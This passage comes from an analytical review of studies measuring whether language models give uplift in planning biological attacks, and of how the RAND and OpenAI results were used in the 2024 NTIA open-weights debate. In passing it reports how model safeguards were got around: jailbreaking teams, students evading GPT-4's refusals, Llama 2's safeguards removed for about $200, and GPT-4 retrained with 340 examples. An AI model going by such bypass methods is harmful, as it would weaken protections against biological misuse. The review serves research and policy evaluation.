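Mouton and colleagues offered three possible explanations for their null result. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have kept anyone from producing a viable plan, or attacks of this kind may be very hard to plan. They noted that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. In support of the third, they cited a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.02%, were biological.

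RAND's main finding was that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. Its researchers had not measured how far beyond, so they could not tell whether the next generation of models might be able to help or the task would stay out of reach for good. They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

The chat logs are better evidence of what the models were capable of than the scores, which don't support a claim about that on their own. Mouton and colleagues read all the logs and found some troubling answers, but nothing critical to a plan that gave the teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. This evidence doesn't depend on having many teams, and summaries of the study could have emphasized it more.

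The logs also contain only the answers that people managed to get, so they don't show whether a model lacked the information or refused to give it. For LLM A in particular, "beyond what the teams could get out of it" would have been more accurate than "beyond its capability".

### OpenAI's hundred participants

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), participants worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, 25 people were randomly assigned to use the internet only and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. OpenAI disqualified anyone in the internet-only condition who used a chatbot or an AI search feature.

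Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody would end up with a complete plan. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Gryphon had also supplied 18 of the 45 researchers on RAND's teams and two of RAND's eight judges, so the two studies drew on some of the same expertise.

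OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students got the standard version with its safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or run code, though participants could search the web themselves.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Their completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, but OpenAI warned that these gains might partly reflect the length of the answers. GPT-4's output can include details that a person searching the web might find but not record. GPT-4 did not make participants faster, their answers more inventive, or the tasks seem easier.

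OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, but also that a sample of 100 could detect only very large effects. It kept the sample small partly because every participant in such a study learns something about making biological threats.

The study had other features that could hide an effect. Some participants who had GPT-4 didn't use it. Participants who missed an early step in a task also lost the marks for the later ones, which may have hidden some of the model's benefit. But lack of time probably wasn't much of a problem, as only two participants failed to finish.

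### Ten comparisons, or fifty, or one

OpenAI said the differences weren't statistically significant. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at that measure, because it would not have corrected for multiple comparisons. Much of the argument about the study concerned this footnote.

Studies correct for multiple comparisons because each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose a company tests a model that gives no help. It compares accuracy on five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes ten comparisons. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company could then wrongly announce that its model helps students with the third task.

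The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a p-value would have to be below 0.005 to count as significant. That brings the chance of any false alarm back down to about 5%.

The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose the model raises scores by 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), which is a fairly large effect. With 25 people in each condition, a test at the 0.05 cut-off would detect it about 79% of the time. At 0.005, this falls to about 43%. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the cut-off to 0.001 and the chance of detecting the effect to about 23%.

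The correction for multiple comparisons is needed to judge which of 50 results to believe. It is unnecessary for someone who decided beforehand to ask only whether GPT-4 made experts more accurate overall, because that is a single comparison.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a well-known critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI had asked one question but used statistics meant for several. The study was about whether a model makes people more accurate, so he thought the obvious test was a single comparison of total accuracy. OpenAI had reported in a footnote that this comparison was statistically significant. Marcus thought the mistake was probably innocent but had led OpenAI to underreport a danger.

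A commenter on Marcus's post replied that a study with dozens of measures obviously has to correct for them, and that failing to do so had contributed to psychology's replication problems. This is a fair point about the individual tasks but less convincing about total accuracy, which is about as natural a summary of the study as anyone could choose. Publicly stating the main comparison before the data came in would have settled the matter. Marcus asked for a follow-up study that did this and included a larger group of experts.

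OpenAI had already conceded part of the argument when it wrote that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, but that a false negative may be far more harmful in a test of dangerous capabilities. The Bonferroni correction is therefore a strange choice for OpenAI's main analysis, because it makes false negatives more likely.

The uncorrected result isn't as strong as Marcus made it sound. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check whether the model improved people's performance but not whether it worsened it. That is defensible in a safety test, but it makes significance easier to reach. A result that just passes a one-sided test at 0.05 has a p-value of 0.10 in the more usual two-sided test. The footnote also doesn't make clear whether "this difference" refers to the experts, the students or everyone together.

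If the footnote refers to the experts and to the same one-sided test, the 95% interval around the gain of 0.88 would at its widest run from about 0.2 points worse to 1.9 points better. On this reading, OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" was too confident, because a mild uplift was its best estimate and the data could also fit one about twice as large.

Marcus's other statistical arguments were weaker. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, as a rough sign of a worrying answer. By this count, the experts with GPT-4 did better than the experts without it on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task, so the five results are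 much less informative than five separate coin flips. Also, the chance that five fair coins all land the same way, heads or tails, is 1 in 16, which would miss the usual 1 in 20 cut-off for statistical significance.

He also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and wrote that one could read this as making success four times more likely. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35 for this difference. He picked the task after seeing the results, which is when a correction for multiple comparisons makes sense.

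RAND's data could also be quoted selectively to sound alarming. Teams using LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams for operational feasibility, coincidentally the same figure as for OpenAI's experts, but 0.50 points lower for biology. Mouton and colleagues reported both results and said the first might be due to chance.

Marcus also complained that OpenAI had reported neither its p-values nor the test it used. He was wrong about the test, since OpenAI named the t-test in an appendix and reported that a second kind of test gave the same result. His more basic point, which doesn't depend on these details, was that a study with 25 people in each condition had not shown that GPT-4 was safe, even if the correction was right.

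### From the reports to the headlines

RAND made progressively stronger claims in describing its study. In the report, Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans. In the abstract, RAND wrote that the models "did not measurably change" the risk of an attack, which still limited the claim to what was measured. DailyAI (2024) reported that the press release was titled *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack*. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) described the models as "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack".

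The newsletter's claim goes well beyond the report. The study could easily have missed a one-point improvement, so it can't show that models are incapable of helping. It also didn't measure the risk of an attack, which depends on laboratory work and on how many people want to attempt one. Most of RAND's publicity kept the warning that later models might be different, but left out the uncertainty about the models RAND had tested.

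Other people's summaries reflected the publicity more than the report. Link posts on two online forums had a title saying that RAND had found "no effect" of current models on the viability of attacks. The title was wrong, but one of the posters was trying to avoid selective citation, having previously shared more alarming claims and thinking it important to publicise a negative result too. Readers on both forums also noticed that RAND had tested only models with their safeguards on, which most of the press missed.

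DailyAI wrote that the report had confirmed the assessment of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released the open Llama models. LeCun had said that a model might save an attacker some time compared with a search engine, but the attacker would still have to do the hard laboratory work. RAND's results were consistent with the first claim but couldn't confirm the second, because nobody in the study did any laboratory work.

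Quartz opened its article on OpenAI's study by saying that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accurately reported the gains of 0.88 and 0.25, then concluded that GPT-4 was no more likely than web search to help build a weapon. It called this a welcome antidote to the anxiety spread by "AI alarmists". That conclusion treats gains that were not statistically significant as if they were zero.

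The blog post *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quoted a news report that overstated the uplift, saying the footnote meant that GPT-4 had given "all participants" a significant advantage. OpenAI hadn't written this, and a significant difference in averages wouldn't mean that everyone benefited. Semafor relayed another outlet's suspicion that OpenAI was playing down the danger to calm lawmakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* was among the more careful accounts, and called the results preliminary at best because GPT-4 had no access to tools.

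OpenAI concluded that access to the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and added that it was unsure how much the increase mattered. This is very different from "doesn't pose a risk". OpenAI also wrote "at most a mild uplift" in the same document, so a reader could accurately quote either statement.

VentureBeat described OpenAI's study as consistent with RAND's, while OpenAI tried to explain why its conclusions were different, citing its larger sample, its use of a model without refusals, its scoring, and its testing of individuals on short tasks instead of teams on long ones. But the numbers don't conflict much. The experts' gain of 0.88 in OpenAI's study and the top of RAND's interval, 0.80, are each about 10% of the range of the scale used. The two scales measure different things, so this comparison is rough, but the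 same modest effect could have produced both results. The conclusions differ mainly because RAND treated its null result as a finding about what models can do, and OpenAI did not treat its own that way.

### Walsh's critique

In March 2024, Walsh argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that readers should treat both studies as guides to better research, not as definitive answers. He objected that neither study tested the making of a weapon, and he had three other main concerns.

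He pointed out that the same score differences could have been significant in a larger study. This is true, but the RAND teams that used models scored lower than those that didn't, so a much larger study with the same difference would have found that models made plans significantly worse. More participants would have made RAND's estimate more precise, but there's no particular reason to think they would have revealed an uplift.

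He also thought that scores left out useful information. Two of RAND's plans could fail for different reasons and get the same score. OpenAI's rule about missed early steps had a similar effect. Knowing which steps people got stuck on, and whether the model got them past those steps, would help policymakers see where to put a safeguard.

Walsh's third concern was whether the results applied to other models and scenarios. This is hard to judge for RAND's study because RAND refused to name its models, so nobody outside the project can check how capable LLM A and LLM B were, repeat the test on them, or say which later models resemble them. OpenAI used five tasks about different agents, although Walsh criticised it for using a single scenario. He was right, though, that the tasks were narrow and that RAND gave its teams more freedom to choose their own approach.

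Even Walsh's critical article left out OpenAI's statement about experts, summarising both studies as concluding that a chatbot gave users no edge in developing plans.

Walsh also noted that people will suspect a conflict of interest when an AI company pays for a study of its own product, but that independent researchers may not be able to get unreleased or modified models, such as the version of GPT-4 without refusals. OpenAI's study was open to that suspicion, while RAND's was done without an unrestricted model. The lack of such a model turned out to matter a great deal for the argument about open weights.

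### Do the results carry over to open models?

Mouton and colleagues did not test retrained models or models without safeguards, which is the case that matters most for open weights. They acknowledged this, and thought that such models might be less capable at the time but that future ones could be both more capable and less restricted.

How much this matters depends on why RAND got a null result. If the refusals were the reason, a model without safeguards might have helped the teams, and the study would be mild evidence against open release. If the models didn't know enough or made too many mistakes, removing the safeguards would have changed little, and the null result would also apply to open models of similar ability. People who cite RAND in defence of open weights are relying on this second explanation.

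RAND's evidence is mixed. The LLM A results fit the first explanation, since its users kept running into refusals. The LLM B results fit the second better, since its users got more answers and still scored lower. RAND's account of the jailbreaking team also fits the second, if one accepts it. Four main teams per model are too few to separate the two explanations much further.

Refusals can't explain why the gain among OpenAI's experts wasn't significant, because their version of GPT-4 rarely refused. A simple keyword search found refusals in about 1% of the experts' conversations, compared with about 10% of the students'. OpenAI also noticed that the students, who used the standard version, spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The small sample and the statistical correction are better explanations for the experts' result.

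The gain was also more than three times as large for the experts as for the students, as one would expect if refusals were holding the students back. But the experts also differed in training, and they may have asked better questions. OpenAI noted that their questions were more detailed. It didn't test the standard version with experts or the version without refusals with students, so its data can't separate the two explanations. Keeping the unrestricted model away from students was a reasonable precaution, but it means that the study provides very little evidence about what a novice could do with an unrestricted model.

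The number in either study most relevant to the debate over open weights is probably the experts' gain of 0.88, which has a wide interval. It is the closest thing to an estimate of what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-4's weights and somebody had removed the safeguards. People with the weights could also have given the model tools or trained it further, and they would have had more than five hours, so their gain might have been larger. But the open models that people could download in early 2024 were generally weaker than GPT-4, so 0.88 may well be too high for those models.

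Neither study compared an open model without safeguards to a closed model with them, so neither estimated the marginal risk of an open release. Marcus wrote in his post that nobody knew whether open models without guardrails would be more useful to bad actors than commercial models with them.

The answer was also likely to change as models improved, as Mouton and colleagues had said of their own result. By the end of 2025, RAND had published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which reached a very different conclusion about newer models.

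## 2024: How the studies were used in the policy debate on open weights

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful AI models. NTIA, part of the department, asked for public comments in February 2024, a few weeks after RAND and OpenAI published their studies, and received 332. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July. Commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right standard but disagreed about what the government should do when nobody had measured it. People on opposite sides cited the same two studies to support their views.

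### A six-step test for marginal risk

Comments from both sides cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which proposes six steps for assessing claims that open models worsen a particular kind of misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues used these steps to grade seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse. For biology, they chose the Llama 2 hackathon run by Gopal and colleagues.

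| Step | What an analysis should cover | Grade for the hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Clear |
| Existing risk | How much danger there is without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences | What already protects people, and how well | Partial |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the internet and closed models | Absent |
| Ease of defence | Whether defences could adapt to the added risk | Absent |
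| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the argument takes for granted | Absent |

The grade for evidence of marginal risk is hard to dispute because the hackathon had no internet-only group. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues added that Gopal and colleagues had not examined what people could get from closed models by jailbreaking or retraining them. The grade for ease of defence seems harsh. Gopal and colleagues had proposed liability and compulsory insurance but got no credit because they gave no evidence that these would work, and it is hard to see what evidence they could have given for a law that didn't exist yet.

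The paper concluded that existing research is "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models for several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons. In preliminary assessments of two other kinds of misuse, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They made no such assessment for biology, so nobody can fairly cite the paper as evidence that open models add little biological risk.

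They mentioned the RAND and OpenAI studies only in a footnote, where they wrote that both found that access to language models "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack. That wording equates a null result with proof of no effect, and many readers will take "significantly" to mean "by much". It also doesn't fit OpenAI's study well, because OpenAI had concluded that GPT-4 may increase experts' access to such information.

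Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues graded only work that discussed openness, so they didn't put either study through the six steps. If they had, both studies would have done well on the comparison with the internet and badly on the comparison between open and closed models. The alarming study got a detailed critique, while the reassuring ones were taken at face value.

### Does the test favour release by default?

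If the government needs proof of marginal risk before it restricts a model, developers can release the model before anyone has that proof, and the release can't be undone. NTIA recognised part of this problem when it wrote that most research uses models that are already public, so it can't measure in advance what a future release will add.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave a partial answer when they wrote that their framework is not a complete method for making release decisions, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. On this view, a lack of evidence for marginal risk doesn't by itself justify a release. But their advice to policymakers was less neutral. They wrote that governments could consider further interventions once research had reduced the uncertainty, if it showed that the marginal risks were significant. Under that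 advice, developers can keep releasing models in the meantime, and the paper doesn't argue that this is the right default when the possible harm is a pandemic.

One of the seven studies, on computer-generated child abuse images, got full marks on every step of the test. That harm was already happening, so the study's researchers could measure how common such images were on online forums and trace most of them to an open image model. Researchers can't count AI-assisted pandemics, or ethically run a full test of whether a model helps to cause one. Evidence of marginal risk is therefore easier to find for common harms than for rare, catastrophic ones. The biology study's poor grade partly reflects its subject, not only its design.

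Another problem is that NTIA's definition of marginal risk requires comparing each new model with the open models already available, so risk can grow substantially through releases that each add only a little. Suppose a government will restrict a release only if it raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by at least 5 percentage points. If the chance starts at 10% and each of five successive open models adds 3 points, the chance reaches 25% without any release meeting the threshold.

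NTIA's warning against releasing an unsafe model just because others exist applies here, but the agency didn't explain how to reconcile it with its definition. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues offered a better solution, writing that an analysis can use other baselines, including hypothetical ones. For example, a government could keep comparing new models with what people could do in 2024, and so notice the whole 15-point rise.

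### One experiment, two summaries

On 27 March 2024, two organisations filed comments with NTIA that described the RAND and OpenAI results very differently. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties non-profit that opposed broad restrictions on open models, quoted RAND's finding of no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans. It also wrote that OpenAI had found "mild uplifts" on "only two of the five metrics", and that these were too small to be significant.

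In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also acknowledged that neither study had found a statistically significant advantage. But it emphasised that the experts in OpenAI's study had improved their accuracy scores on "all five metrics".

Both counts can be right. CDT, which reported in its comment that GPT-4 helped on two out of five, seems to have counted the five things OpenAI measured, of which only accuracy and completeness improved. Johns Hopkins seems to have reached five out of five in its comment by counting the tasks.

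Neither count is a good summary. CDT's count gives every measure equal weight, although accuracy matters more than how easy the work felt. The same people did all five tasks in the Johns Hopkins count, so the results are not five separate confirmations. Neither organisation mentioned that the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10, or how uncertain that figure was. This information would have been more useful to NTIA than either count.

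CDT also wrote that both studies had concluded that models provide essentially the same information as the internet. That is close to what RAND wrote, but it isn't what OpenAI concluded. CDT described OpenAI's participants as teams of researchers, but they worked alone and half were students. It then said it would be reasonable to assume that tests of chemical and nuclear risks would give similar results, although it knew of no published tests and was itself asking others for better evidence.

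Johns Hopkins was also selective. It treated the experts' non-significant gain as a hint that future models might help attackers, but left out the lower scores of RAND's teams with models. The gain is fair to cite as weak evidence, since it is more likely if the model helps. By the same reasoning, the lower scores are weak evidence that RAND's models didn't help.

It cited the hackathon study more carefully, saying that Gopal and colleagues had removed Llama 2's safeguards with about $200 of computing, which their study did show. A footnote added that they had not compared the model's help with access to the internet alone.

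CDT wrote that earlier papers claiming a severe biological risk tended to cite each other without evidence. It supported this with 1a3orn's 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, which had traced the biology citations of one policy paper and so was weak support for a claim about the earlier papers in general.

The two organisations also disagreed about whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back, and the RAND and OpenAI studies couldn't settle the question. CDT argued that the main obstacles are materials and logistics, so governments would do better to secure laboratories and screen DNA orders. Johns Hopkins accepted that planning an attack is very different from carrying one out, but thought the practical barriers were falling as well, partly because researchers can now pay to use automated laboratories remotely. It added that nobody had tested a model trained specifically on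 relevant material such as virology papers, or a language model used with biological design tools (AI systems that help design proteins or DNA).

### Who had to prove what

CDT wanted the government to have meaningful evidence of how likely and how severe the marginal risks were before it made policy. It acknowledged that a developer can't withdraw an open model or reliably police its users, and called this difference "clearly relevant". But it pointed to studies in which researchers had broken the safeguards of closed models. In one, researchers retrained GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, using 340 examples, and got around its safeguards 95% of the time. If closed models are that easy to misuse, the marginal risk of opening them is smaller, at least until the company notices and blocks the user.

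A comment from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, had 21 signatories writing in a personal capacity, including Kapoor and Bommasani. They argued that anyone who claims that open models pose unique risks must show how these models differ from search engines, Wikipedia and closed models, among other things. They also wrote that substantive requirements for developers should be based on substantial empirical evidence.

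The comment goes further than the framework paper, which offers the six steps as a way to organise evidence and warns that they can't decide a release on their own. The comment uses a similar test to decide which side prevails when the evidence is missing. It cites neither RAND nor OpenAI's biology study, though both seem to support its case.

The paper and the two comments also come from overlapping groups. Two of the paper's 25 authors worked at CDT, and several others signed the Stanford comment. Another author worked at Meta, which releases open models. As with the shared funding behind the 2023 studies, these ties don't show that anyone's argument is wrong, but they are a reason not to count the same argument as three independent opinions.

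Some comments didn't rely on the studies. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, asked the agency to presume that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks, as they believed the history of open-source software had shown. Writing for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, they argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI instead of restricting models. They compared this to electricity, saying that nobody regulates power stations to prevent house fires caused by home repairs.

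Punishing misuse instead of withholding models makes sense when the harm is limited and a court can compensate the victims. It is much weaker against a pandemic, because no attacker could pay for the damage and some might be willing to die to cause it. It also leaves little role for uplift studies, since even a large measured uplift would not be a reason to withhold a model.

Chilson and Whitehair also argued that model weights are similar to computer source code, which a US court ruled in the 1990s was speech protected by the constitution. If courts agreed, the government would have to justify restricting model weights, whatever scientists thought the default should be.

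On the other side, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Johns Hopkins wanted more limited rules aimed at the worst biological risks, such as models that would make it substantially easier to create a virus that could start a pandemic. It also suggested that the government consider whether narrow export controls might be justified in future. It agreed that more research was needed, but thought that a "reasonable probability" of meaningful help to attackers was enough reason to start planning.

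Much of the apparent disagreement about evidence was therefore about how much to require. CDT and Johns Hopkins both accepted the marginal risk standard and knew that the two studies had produced null results. CDT concluded that the case for restrictions had not been made, while Johns Hopkins concluded that the government should prepare for that case to become stronger. These positions conflict only because preparing takes time and a release can't be undone.

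### NTIA's claim that no model offers uplift

NTIA made its strongest statement about biological and other weapons in the *Public Safety* chapter of its report. The agency wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with information on the internet.

The sentence's only footnote gives a counterexample and no supporting evidence. The counterexample is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. NTIA didn't explain how AlphaFold would help anyone make a weapon, so it may not be a good counterexample.

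The obvious source for the claim was RAND's study, which NTIA cited in five other footnotes in the same chapter.

| What NTIA wrote | Does RAND's experiment support it? |
|---|---|
| It may be hard to monitor people who modify open models | No. RAND didn't test modified models |
| Language models can provide dual-use information or act as chemistry assistants, and users can retrain open ones | Only the point about information. RAND studied biological planning and didn't test retrained models |
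| It is unclear how what open models provide compares with closed models and search engines | Yes. The result was inconclusive, and RAND didn't test models without safeguards |
| Earlier evaluations may not cover all the relevant models | Yes. RAND tested two, which it didn't name |
| Making a weapon takes expertise and laboratory equipment | No. The participants did no laboratory work, though few people dispute the point |

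The footnote on monitoring cites RAND and page 19 of CDT's comment. That page summarizes the RAND and OpenAI null results and doesn't address monitoring, which CDT discusses on page 18. The footnote would fit the claim about uplift much better, so NTIA may have misplaced it while editing. This is only a guess, and the footnote wouldn't be enough to support the uplift claim anyway.

RAND's data on two older models did not rule out a modest improvement in people's plans. They can't show that no model in July 2024 offered uplift, especially for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which RAND didn't study. NTIA could have written, accurately, that no published controlled study had found a statistically significant uplift in its main results. That wording would also have shown readers how little anyone had tested.

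The claim that no model offers any uplift over the internet also conflicts with other parts of the chapter. NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how the weapons-related information from open models compares with what people can find through search engines, but the claim would largely answer that question. The agency also wrote that earlier evaluations might not have covered all the relevant models, in which case it couldn't know that none of them offered uplift.

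The chapter doesn't cite OpenAI's study, but it cites two pages that describe it: page 19 of CDT's comment, where the phrase "mild uplifts" appears, and page 5 of the Johns Hopkins comment, which includes the sentence about all five metrics. NTIA quoted the Johns Hopkins page on another subject, a biological design tool that users had retrained within a month of its release. If the agency had discussed OpenAI's results, it would have had to explain why an average gain of 0.88 points among experts counted as no uplift.

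### A recommendation with two halves

NTIA's policy conclusion was more cautious than its claim that no current model offers uplift. In *Recommendations*, the report's closing chapter, the agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were currently appropriate or that they would never be appropriate. This finding matches its statement that the marginal risk was unclear and doesn't depend on the uplift claim, so the recommendation is the better source to cite for what NTIA concluded.

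The two halves of NTIA's conclusion set very different standards, although they sound balanced. Hardly anyone could prove that restrictions will never be appropriate, so NTIA conceded very little by saying that the evidence doesn't prove it. The real alternative to restricting open weights now is to leave them unrestricted for now. If NTIA had also found the evidence insufficient to justify that, it would have had to explain why releases should continue in the meantime.

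NTIA wrote that limits on sharing weights would place substantial burdens on people who build and use open models, and should therefore "require significant evidence of risk". It sided with CDT and the Stanford signatories on the burden of proof. It also argued that banning releases would make it harder to gather the evidence that the government needed. This argument applies well to research that requires access to the weights, such as work on how models function internally, but less well to uplift studies. OpenAI didn't have to publish GPT-4's weights to give its experts a version that answered dangerous questions.

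Supporters of openness welcomed the report and emphasised the findings that supported their position. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, said NTIA had correctly concluded that many supposed justifications for restrictions were "not supported by concrete evidence". This criticised the case for restrictions more strongly than NTIA had, since NTIA found the evidence insufficient in both directions. In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), the policy director of New America's Open Technology Institute stressed the benefits of open models for public safety, competition and research.

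Supporters of restrictions could have quoted the report just as accurately, because NTIA refused to rule restrictions out and warned that the evidence to justify them might emerge only after the models were public.

NTIA's main answer to that warning was to monitor closed models. Open models tend to reach the same abilities later, so tests of the leading closed models can show what open ones will soon be able to do. The agency called the gap between closed and open models the "policymaking runway" and recommended that the government measure it, set thresholds for specific risks in advance, and consider acting when a model crossed one. This addresses the problem of default release better than anything in the framework paper, because the government can collect evidence about an ability before anyone publishes the weights of a model that has it.

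Studies of closed models can warn officials about open ones in time only if open models take long enough to catch up. RAND tested models from summer 2023 and published its results in January 2024, so roughly half a year passed before officials could have acted on them, and they would then have needed time to write a rule. NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones within "months or years". If that took only months, open weights with the same abilities could be public before the study was published. NTIA also acknowledged that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

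## 2025: New claims of danger from stronger models, and a changed burden of proof

The early null results remained influential well into 2025. In December 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that publicly available language models did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone. It quoted a similar statement from January 2024 by a US commission on biotechnology. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of dangers from AI, reported the commission's view with the date "as of late 2024", which made a judgement about the models of 2023 appear to cover much stronger ones.

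By then, however, a RAND working paper had argued that AI models already increased the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic had also put extra safeguards on a new Claude model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices build such weapons.

### Three models and the argument about tacit knowledge

In June, Brent and McKelvey (2025) released the working paper *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. In conversations with three models from 2024, they asked for help recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. One was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and the others were the closed models ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

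Brent and McKelvey argued that existing safety assessments underestimated the danger, partly because the benchmarks left out ways a model could help both novices and skilled people. They mainly disputed the assumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by practice that people can't easily put into words. In the final version, which RAND published on 31 December, they warned that assessments relying on this assumption may create "a false sense of security".

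*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from a University of Virginia researcher, explains Brent and McKelvey's argument. They break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as choosing between methods or working out why a step failed. They argue that once someone can put one of these into words, it is no longer tacit, and a model can supply it. Their main example is Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but made the explosives for his 2011 attack in Norway using information from the internet. They consider his chemistry more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses.

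Breivik's example is good evidence that a determined novice can learn difficult practical work from text. But he did it without a language model, so it doesn't show how much a model would add, and it could even suggest that the internet is enough. It is also only one success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up.

### How RAND came to publish both conclusions

In January 2024, RAND had reported that the "existing generation" of models did not measurably change the risk of an attack. The new paper's title said that contemporary models increased that risk. The first publication tested attack planning, while the second examined laboratory guidance from models about a year newer, so the two don't strictly contradict each other.

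The two papers were also different kinds of publication. The 2024 study was a research report, while the final version of the 2025 paper appeared in "Expert Insights", a series in which RAND presents perspectives on policy issues. This helps explain how both could carry RAND's name, but the later paper was not a lone dissent. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes an article that Brent and McKelvey wrote with Jason Matheny, RAND's president. The article said that biological technology, "now boosted by artificial intelligence", had made producing diseases simpler than ever.

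Newer models may well explain the change of view, but nobody had shown that by repeating RAND's experiment. RAND said in 2024 that a more sensitive study would need more models, more researchers and teams that differed less in irrelevant ways. Brent and McKelvey used a different method, so their paper can neither update nor refute RAND's result.

### The missing control group, again

The main objection to the 2023 studies applies equally here. Brent and McKelvey had no control group, so their conversations with the models can't support the word "increase" in the title. Their design was also weaker than the 2023 hackathon's in one way, because they did the questioning themselves and did not test whether novices could get or use the same answers.

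A small study from that March suggests how much this matters. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a danger that most biologists didn't yet know about. A forthcoming report would warn that mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules, could be catastrophic. Esvelt, who co-founded SecureBio and had worked on both 2023 studies, gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if somebody released such bacteria. Ten had the model and web search, and two had web search only.

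| Who answered | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.5 |
| Biologists with web search only | 43.5 |
| A magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |

The difference between the two groups of biologists was not statistically significant, and the control group of two was too small to show much. Esvelt called the work a case study. It is more useful to compare the biologists with Esvelt, who used the same model. The biologists mostly accepted its early, mistaken assertions. Esvelt, who already knew the answer, kept asking it for examples and asking it to reconsider, while trying not to give anything away. That model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the three that Brent and McKelvey questioned. Their task was different, but the result is a reason not to assume that novices can get whatever experts can from a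 model.

1a3orn had made the most detailed case for the control-group objection in *Propaganda or Science*, and the Center for Democracy & Technology had cited that essay to NTIA. Both had good reason to raise the objection again, but neither seems to have published a reply to Brent and McKelvey.

The paper also complicates the case for restricting open weights, because only one of its three models was open and the two closed ones gave accurate guidance too. If that finding is right, it supports 1a3orn's argument that closed models would provide much of the same help, and the marginal risk of releasing Llama 3.1 was small at the time.

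### Ten novices in a laboratory

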